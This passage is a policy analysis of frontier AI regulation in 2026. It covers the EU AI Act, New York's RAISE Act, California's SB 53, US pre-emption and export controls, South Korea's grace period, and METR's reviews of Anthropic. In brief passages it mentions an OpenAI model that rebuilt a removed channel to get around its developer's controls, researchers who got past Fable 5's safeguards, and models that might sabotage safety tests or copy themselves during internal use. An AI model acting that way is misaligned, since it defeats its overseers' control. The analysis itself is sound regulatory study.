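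If the AI Office finds them inadequate and then starts an evaluation, opens proceedings or makes commitments binding, it was using the autumn of 2026 to prepare. Closing the case would also count, if the office published its reasons. If it finds a breach and then returns to confidential talks with no deadline or explanation, that is forbearance. Opening an investigation would not permanently settle the question, because an office can leave an investigation open for years.

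The missing report from May is the clearest test of whether the office is choosing not to enforce the rules. The office can decide whether OpenAI should have reported that incident without access to a model or new science, and a few lawyers could prepare the case, so a lack of staff would not be a convincing reason for inaction. Legal doubt would be more convincing, because a regulator is not being lenient when it declines to enforce a rule it believes doesn't apply. But the Commission has said publicly that the duties cover a model from the start of its main training run. If it holds to that reading and still takes no action on the missing report by, say, August 2027, a year after its powers began, forbearance will be the most likely explanation.

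## Repeal, renegotiation and pre-emption in the United States and South Korea

Removing Article 55 from the EU's AI Act would require the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council. In the United States, President Trump revoked the closest federal equivalent, Executive Order 14110, on his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress. New York rewrote its law on the most capable models within months of adopting it, and the federal government has tried to override such state laws. South Korea's law is in force, but the government has promised not to impose fines yet.

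### The reporting order of 2023

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind companies only where an existing statute allows it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about:

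- any training run, under way or planned, that used more than 10^26 operations, and how they protected it from intruders;
- who held the model's weights, and how they were keeping them safe;
- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities; and
- any very large computing cluster they acquired, including its location and power.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10^23 operations. Training the largest version of ESM3, the protein model that the EU's Guidelines leave out, probably took about ten times that many.

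A cluster had to be reported if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, it would reach the 10^26 operations that made a training run reportable in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. The government could therefore have learned of the hardware before anyone used it to train a dangerous model. But the order gave the government no new power to stop a release, whatever the test results showed.

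President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump later credited the repeal to a different order, signed three days afterwards, which told agencies to undo what they had done under Biden's. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had collected some information in that time but had not finalized its proposed rule for quarterly reports.

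The repeal ended the duty to report, but some voluntary testing continued. Anthropic and OpenAI had separate agreements that gave a federal institute access to their new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements did not include every frontier company or make test results public. A developer without an agreement no longer had to tell the federal government that it was training a very large model.

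The next president can revoke an executive order without a vote, consultation or evidence that it has failed. A finished Commerce Department rule would have lasted somewhat longer, since an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it repeals a rule. The nearest EU equivalent to the order is the Commission's Guidelines, which the Commission can withdraw by itself. The duties they interpret would survive, whereas the American duties disappeared with the order.

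### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and, on 27 March 2026, signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the bill as passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with the replacement (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

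| Point | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had trained a model with over 10^26 operations and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Those that train a model with over 10^26 operations, but the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
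| Dangerous releases | Barred if they would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such bar, but large developers must follow their own published framework |
| Incidents to report | Events that show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already hurt someone |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
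| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The law's scope widened in some ways and narrowed in others. Any developer above the compute threshold must now publish basic information about a new model and report incidents, whatever it spent on training. But a laboratory that spends $2 billion on training and earns $300 million a year no longer has to publish a safety framework, unless it belongs to a group with higher revenue. The section on violations provides fines only for large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

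**The ban on dangerous releases** was the most demanding part of the original bill. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amended section on violations mentions only fines.

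The original standard of "unreasonable" risk was vague, and a developer could have argued that its risk was reasonable because its rivals took the same one. The replacement, though, lets each company write the standard by which the state will judge it. A company with a weak framework can comply quite easily, although it must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and give a reason. The amended act still forbids some releases, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details.

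The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline for **incident reporting** but narrowed what developers must report. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the original text would have required the developer to report the theft if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, as it surely would. The amended text requires a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", by which time the report is of little use as an early warning.

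It is less clear whether the amended act would require a report of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so a report would be required only if a model had deceived its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had thereby shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. One of OpenAI's models did rebuild a channel that the company had removed, but it is debatable whether that was deception.

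The fines fell by 90%. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the new maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue. The EU AI Act's maximum of 3% would be 15 times as high.

The amendment also added protections. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive these summaries and incident reports, and the developers will pay its costs. The definition of catastrophic risk now explicitly includes a model escaping its developer's control, and the casualty threshold has been lowered to more than 50 people. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. That is fair for transparency, but the original bill also restricted when companies could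 release a model.

#### Whether this was a change after enactment

Formally, the bill was rolled back after enactment, since it became law in December 2025 and the legislature repealed and replaced it the following March. Counting 90 days from the signature, the original text would have taken effect on 19 March 2026, eight days before the governor signed its replacement. It is very unlikely that anyone enforced it in those eight days.

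New York's governor could have vetoed the RAISE Act, and she made her signature conditional on amendments, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Without an agreement on those amendments, the bill might not have become law. Her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), set out the agreed changes and continued: "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

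The RAISE Act is better understood as a law whose negotiation finished late than as a settled law that was later weakened, because the December text never had the support of everyone whose consent it needed. The final text is still less protective than the first. The amended act would make it easier for a developer to release a dangerous model, and the main reason for most of the changes was consistency with California, not evidence that the original rules had failed.

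The EU has no official with a comparable veto. Once the Parliament and the Council have adopted a text, the Commission cannot force them to weaken it by refusing to sign. Developers who wanted to soften the AI Act after its adoption had to try to influence the Code or wait for an amending law.

### California's SB 53 and federal pre-emption

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the model for New York's amendment, so the two laws share a compute threshold, a revenue test and most of their duties. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. It also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

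Opponents of such laws first tried to block them in Congress. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill almost unanimously. A second attempt failed that autumn, during debate on another large bill. Some of Trump's supporters opposed the idea, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, who called it "AI Amnesty" in a message quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

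Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or an agency with the necessary power from Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore works indirectly:

1. The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
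2. The Commerce Department lists state laws that it considers onerous, and those states lose access to some federal broadband money.
3. Agencies examine whether they can attach similar conditions to other grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
5. The president's advisers draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

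The third step could weaken a state AI law without changing its text. A state that already has such a law could keep its federal grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts.

The order names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against that law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But the fourth step threatens SB 53 more directly, because SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties. The Commerce Department must also look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the constitutional right to free speech.

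#### The patchwork argument

The case for overriding the states has four steps:

1. States are passing AI laws that require different things.
2. Following many different laws costs much more than following one, and the cost slows American developers down, start-ups most of all.
3. A single national standard would avoid this cost and still protect the public.
4. The federal government should therefore block the most burdensome state laws, even before a national standard exists.

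The first premise is weak for frontier models. The two leading state laws are now very similar, and a company can satisfy both incident deadlines by always meeting the shorter one. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own. Defenders of pre-emption can reply that this similarity could easily be lost. New York's original bill differed a good deal from California's law, and the next state to legislate may have a governor who doesn't insist on alignment.

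The second premise is plausible for laws that cover ordinary uses of AI, where a small firm may have customers in 50 states. It does not hold for SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, because most of their duties do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and almost no start-up uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the national standard. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would combine a federal framework with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Most of the disagreement over pre-emption is about whether to let states add stricter rules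 to a federal minimum, which would keep more protection but would not give companies uniformity.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. If the problem is inconsistency, the solution is one set of rules, but blocking state laws first would leave developers with no rules until Congress agreed on some. Supporters can answer that Congress is slow and that companies bear the costs of inconsistent state laws in the meantime. For frontier models, though, those costs are modest, since the largest developers already published safety frameworks before any state required them.

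A better argument for a federal law, mentioned only briefly in the order, is that many of the leading developers are based in California. Its legislature therefore in effect writes rules for models used in every other state, by people who have no vote in California. This is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but not a reason to prefer having no rules.

Pre-emption of state laws can be hard to undo, as the 1974 law on employee benefits showed. The three-year limit in the 2026 draft would reduce that danger, because the pre-emption would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

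#### Up to the November elections

Congress had not passed any of this by the elections of November 2026. In September, two Republican senators and a Democrat were negotiating a safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections concerned electricity costs.

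Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027. This makes a broad block on state laws with no federal duties in return much less likely, but Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the veto creates an opportunity for light-touch federal rules. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but think a federal standard is possible. A compromise would probably pre-empt some state laws in return for some federal duties, and could weaken or strengthen SB 53 depending on its terms. SB 53 was still in force in December 2026.

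### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, so for most of the year it applied alongside the EU's rules for models. Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

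A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The model with 400 billion parameters used earlier as an example, at 3.6 × 10^25, is well above the European threshold and well below the Korean one. To reach 10^26, its developer would have to train it on

10^26 / (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 42 trillion instead of 15 trillion.

Besides meeting the compute threshold, a system must use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the ministry's position was that no model in the world met the criteria. But xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had probably already passed the compute threshold, since Epoch AI had estimated that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The ministry may have relied on the other two conditions, or on developers rarely publishing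 their compute figures. Newer models make its position harder to defend on compute, but the other conditions still give it wide discretion. The Act's strictest duties may therefore have applied to nobody in their first year.

The ministry also announced it would not impose fines for at least a year and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations. The grace period cannot end before 22 January 2027.

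Unlike the Commission during the EU's year without fines, the Korean ministry already has the power to fine but has announced in advance that it will not use it for at least a year. The ministry can extend this grace period without a vote or end it at any time after the promised year, whereas the EU needed an amending law to move the dates for high-risk systems.

The case for the grace period is reasonable. The government finished the detailed decree only shortly before the law took effect, so companies had little time to learn what it required. The grace period also does little to weaken deterrence, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars. Even without the grace period, the ministry must first order a developer that neglects its safety duties to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. For a large developer, the limits on investigations matter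 more than the missing fines, because without an investigation the ministry may never learn about the problem.

### Voluntary access and export controls in 2026

The US government publicly renounced any power to license AI models. Ten days later, it forced a company to withdraw two models.

Trump made the renunciation in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. About two weeks earlier, he had cancelled a signing ceremony roughly three hours before it was due to begin. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks had telephoned that morning with a concern from parts of the industry that voluntary review could become licensing. The draft would have given the government access to new models up to 90 days early, which the final version reduced to 30.

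The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order provided the basis for a workable system but objected that nothing in it was compulsory.

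Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using the models. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the ban the first known use of export controls of its kind.

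Most of what the public knows about the reasons for the directive comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models.

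The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. In its announcement, the department referred to the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a wide release around 8 July.

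#### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. A company that has seen a rival lose its best product overnight will not treat the next request as optional. The center is a left-leaning think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

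On a more cautious reading, the export controls may have been a single response to a security report, and OpenAI did agree to the delay. Companies may also have welcomed the June order because it offered some predictability. But if the administration wanted the arrangement to be truly voluntary, it could have published the terms. It completed the framework in early August and has kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who may see it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the framework.

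The episode therefore shows that a government can reject binding rules for AI models in public and still control them tightly through a law written for another purpose. The ways of stopping a dangerous model differ mainly in what officials must show and who can check them:

| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed | A court, at the attorney general's request | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | Court proceedings |
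| AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission | That restriction, withdrawal or recall is necessary and appropriate | The Court of Justice |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department | A national security concern, with no public details | Very little in practice |

The American method was by far the fastest. If a model were about to help someone cause a catastrophe, speed would matter more than published reasons, and Article 93 might be too slow. But officials who can use a power without explanation can easily misuse it against a company they dislike. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

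The framework is also narrow. The test in the June order measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify. It also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), although nobody can recall those after release.

The early-access arrangement is no more durable than Biden's order was. Trump or a successor could end it with one signature, and the public might not notice, since it has never seen the terms. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress want Congress to replace the arrangement with a statute. Anthropic asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", while the center wants a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. Such a law would be harder for a president to abuse or a successor to cancel,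 but for now it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

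## Which provisions do most to reduce catastrophic risk

How much it matters that a provision is delayed or diluted depends on what it would have prevented. The AI Act's duties on the most capable models target systemic risk, a legal term that only partly overlaps with catastrophic risk. Systemic risk could include harms that kill nobody, such as a model discriminating against millions of job applicants, but it may exclude a specialised biology model such as ESM3, however dangerous that model is.

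CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Every signatory to the chapter must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first three could each kill a very large number of people fairly directly. Harmful manipulation gets less weight here because it would more likely contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, for instance by worsening a political crisis.

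Most of the provisions help with only some of the ways these harms can begin. A terrorist might misuse a model that anyone can pay to use, a foreign intelligence service might steal a model, or a model might act against its developer's wishes before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

### Testing a model and deciding on its release

Suppose a new model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous pathogen. **Capability evaluation** prevents harm if the company tests for that ability, gets the model to perform at its best, recognises the result as dangerous and tells the people who decide on the release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires state-of-the-art tests and some open-ended probing for unexpected abilities. One accepted method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The company must also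 send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can read some raw answers instead of relying on scores.

The second step in the chain is the most likely to fail, because a tester who prompts the model poorly, or sets tasks that are too easy, will underestimate what it can do. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone (METR, 2026).

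**Risk thresholds** link test results to decisions about the model. For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. It must leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or safeguards fail. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. For the pathogen model, this could mean adding filters, testing whether people can get around them, and postponing the release if they can.

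This is the closest EU equivalent to the ban on dangerous releases that New York dropped from its RAISE Act, but the company defines what is acceptable, judges whether its model has reached a tier, and can change the tiers. If it changes them, it must log the change, explain it and send the AI Office the new version within five business days.

**External evaluation** can catch what the company's own testers missed or preferred not to find, but the voluntary arrangements of 2026 show how limited it can be. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could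 have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

The Code has better terms for testing after release. Signatories must normally give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against them for what they publish. A company can usually delay publication by at most 30 business days. But the public already has the model by the time this testing takes place. There may also be too few evaluators, as Christoph considers the pool of people qualified to test frontier models even smaller than the AI Office's staff.

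### Risks inside the company

A company's staff may spend months using its most capable model to write code, run experiments and train a successor before anyone outside the company can use it. If the model had goals its developer did not intend, it could use that time to sabotage safety tests or copy itself elsewhere, and a decision not to sell it would come too late to prevent this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of this danger, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

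**Coverage of internal use** would address this by making the company test the model and restrict what it can do before employees rely on it. The Code's rule on acceptable risk already applies to developing and using a model as well as releasing it, and signatories must run lighter tests at chosen points during development. Torchio and Goodger therefore overstate slightly when they criticise the Code for having no measures against the risks of internal models.

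The company does not have to complete its first full assessment until it is ready to release the model, and the AI Office gets the resulting report at about the same time. A company could also argue that a model used only by its own researchers never reaches the market. Afterwards, the office gets a partial view from the reports, each of which must describe how the company uses the model to develop other models and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. New York's amended RAISE Act will require more, through regular summaries of internal risks.

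**Protection of model weights** matters because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Nobody can recall the copy. Security prevents theft if the company expects the right attackers, builds defences that can stop them and maintains those defences until it deletes or publishes the weights. Under the Code, each company sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders and non-state outsiders but has to cover foreign intelligence services only if the company expects them. A leading developer would struggle to justify not expecting them.

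The Code exempts a model from this measure if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the measure does not stop a developer from deliberately publishing dangerous weights.

**Whistleblower protection** helps when a company knows about a danger and hides it. An engineer who has seen a suppressed test result can tell the AI Office which document to ask for, and the office can demand it. Few other measures would reveal such a document. The experts who drafted the safety chapter thought existing legal protections were too limited and asked for a dedicated channel to the AI Office, with the same rights whistleblowers have when reporting to national authorities. The Commission now has a secure reporting tool. The Code itself mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture,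 and it is doubtful how far EU law protects an employee in San Francisco. California's SB 53 may protect that employee better.

### What the AI Office learns and what it can stop

**Notification before release** can give the office months of warning, because it can be due during training. A signatory then has four weeks to finalize its safety framework, and must finish at least two weeks before release. But the notice contains little about what the model can do. The full report is due at release, or up to 15 business days later if the office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim version first. Early notice prevents harm only if officials use it to ask questions or start an evaluation.

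**Incident reporting** reduces risk by preventing repeat accidents. A company notices that its model has caused serious harm, finds the cause and tells the office, which can then check whether other developers have the same weakness. The Code requires updates every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution. It also states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may ease companies' legal concerns about reporting.

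The obvious weakness of incident reporting is that the first accident may be the catastrophe. Reports of near misses would be the most valuable, but signatories have to pass on data about near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident. Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed, and OpenAI was slow to discover that its models had intruded into Hugging Face.

**The power to restrict or withdraw a model** is the only one of these measures that lets a public authority overrule a company. But the office has to gather evidence first, and by then the model may have been on sale for months. An order would also apply only in the EU, so a terrorist elsewhere could still use the model, and its developer could still use it internally. Much of this power's value is probably in deterrence, because a company that expects an order may fix the problem first.

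### A ranking

The table ranks the provisions by how much they could reduce catastrophic risk if companies and the AI Office carried them out properly. Provisions rank higher if they work before harm becomes irreversible and do not need several others to succeed first. Nobody has data on catastrophes that these rules prevented, so the order is a judgement.

| Rank | Provision | Reason for its place | Weakest point |
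|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thresholds tied to a decision | Stops a dangerous model before release | The company sets and applies them |
| 2 | Capability evaluation | Without it, nobody knows that a threshold has been reached | Tests that are too easy |
| 3 | Coverage of internal use | Applies to the strongest models, at the earliest point | The AI Office sees little before release |
| 4 | Protection of weights | A theft undoes every other safeguard for good | The company chooses which attackers to plan for |
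| 5 | External evaluation | Checks the company's tests and its judgement | Limited access and few evaluators |
| 6 | Power to restrict or withdraw | Backs up the company's own decision | Slow, and limited to the EU |
| 7 | Whistleblower protection | May expose what a company hides | Uncertain protection outside the EU |
| 8 | Incident reporting | Prevents repetition | Few near misses, late discovery |
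| 9 | Notification before release | Tells officials where to look | Stops nothing by itself |

Whether a binding threshold or outside evaluation ranks first depends on how well tests work. In an invented example, a company's tests detect a dangerous ability 70% of the time, and without a binding threshold the company acts on 60% of what it detects. It then stops 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of dangerous models. An outside evaluator who catches half of what the company missed raises detection to 85% and the share of models stopped to 51%. With a binding threshold instead of an outside evaluator, the company acts on 90% of what it detects and stops 63%.

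If the company's tests detect only 30% of dangerous abilities, the order is reversed, and an outside evaluator helps more than the threshold. The company alone stops 18%. Adding the threshold raises this to 27%, while adding an outside evaluator instead raises it to 39%. So if tests keep falling behind the models, outside evaluators should rank higher, provided they can still find dangerous abilities that the company misses.

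Internal use is the most debatable entry. Someone who mainly fears terrorists would rank it low, because terrorists can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, but someone more worried about loss of control might put it first.

Experts also disagree about where to strengthen the rules. Torchio and Goodger want interim reports and stronger whistleblower protection, which both concern the lower half of the table. An early report helps only if somebody has time to read it and can act on it quickly. The drafters of the safety chapter focused more on the AI Office itself. In July 2025 they asked for 100 people in its safety unit, which had 38 a year later. They also wanted the stricter duties to concentrate on the most advanced models and had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be affected.

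### Whether the duties change anything

The claim that these duties lower catastrophic risk rests on three premises:

1. the duties require more than companies would do anyway;
2. companies comply; and
3. compliance changes what companies decide about developing, securing or releasing a model.

It also assumes that no other developer releases an equally dangerous model instead. This is more plausible in the EU market, where the same duties apply to everyone, than worldwide.

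The most detailed evidence on the first premise predates the final Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the measures under the third draft's 16 safety commitments with public documents from more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

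Most of the measures in the draft were ones that several leading developers already said they took. This is good evidence that the measures are feasible and suggests that they add less for those companies. But the survey compared documents, not behaviour, and did not assess whether anyone would comply with the law. Only five of more than a dozen companies had matching statements, and a dangerous model may come from the developer with the weakest safety practices.

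By late 2025, written safety frameworks were normal among the best-known developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code. All five frameworks dated from that year, and Google DeepMind's was already at version 3.0. Companies revise these documents often, and without a law they can also weaken them whenever safety measures put them at a competitive disadvantage.

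Some companies went further in 2026. In August Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering the previous six months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed its many voluntary disclosures, some of them alarming. Meta, which has not signed the Code, let METR assess the agents it uses internally. These examples weaken the first premise for the most open companies, but it is stronger for those that disclose less and for particular requirements, such as unredacted reports to a regulator and fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. The Act's duties had also applied for a year by then, so it is difficult to say what companies would have done without it.

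The record on the second premise is mixed. Most large Western developers signed the Code, but OpenAI failed to report an incident in May 2026. A company can also break a commitment without knowing it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous content. After finding the gap, it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse.

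A company can also do a risk assessment badly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI doing research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The evidence came partly from a small survey of employees, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

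The third premise has the least support. METR expected Anthropic to correct the February report, so outside review changed a document. But there seems to be no public case of a provider cancelling or delaying a release because of Article 55. That is weak evidence against the duties, since companies rarely announce such decisions and the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. No one yet knows whether the duties have made models safer.

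### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most informative case so far concerns the speed of AI research. If AI makes research much faster, companies have less time to check whether each model is safe, and people may understand less about how the next one was developed. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with access to internal data that outsiders normally never see.

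Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's work at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate based on an index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

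Signatories must update the AI Office on their most capable models every six months. At 1.9 times the old rate, about as much progress happens between updates as used to happen in eleven months.

#### What access added

Public data would have given a weaker picture. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR thinks that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Internal models also made a difference. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent ones raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

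METR could also compare what Anthropic published in August with what it wrote privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said the effect of AI on the company's research was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

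A reader of the public statement would hardly have guessed how close the number was, though the statement was not false. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later judged from the full assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

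A company that writes its own threshold can also interpret it generously, and outsiders need the underlying numbers to challenge that interpretation. This supports ranking external evaluation above measures that only inform the AI Office.

#### What redaction removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration of research. Readers can therefore check the benchmark estimate but have to trust METR on the rest, including the reasons for expecting research to keep speeding up.

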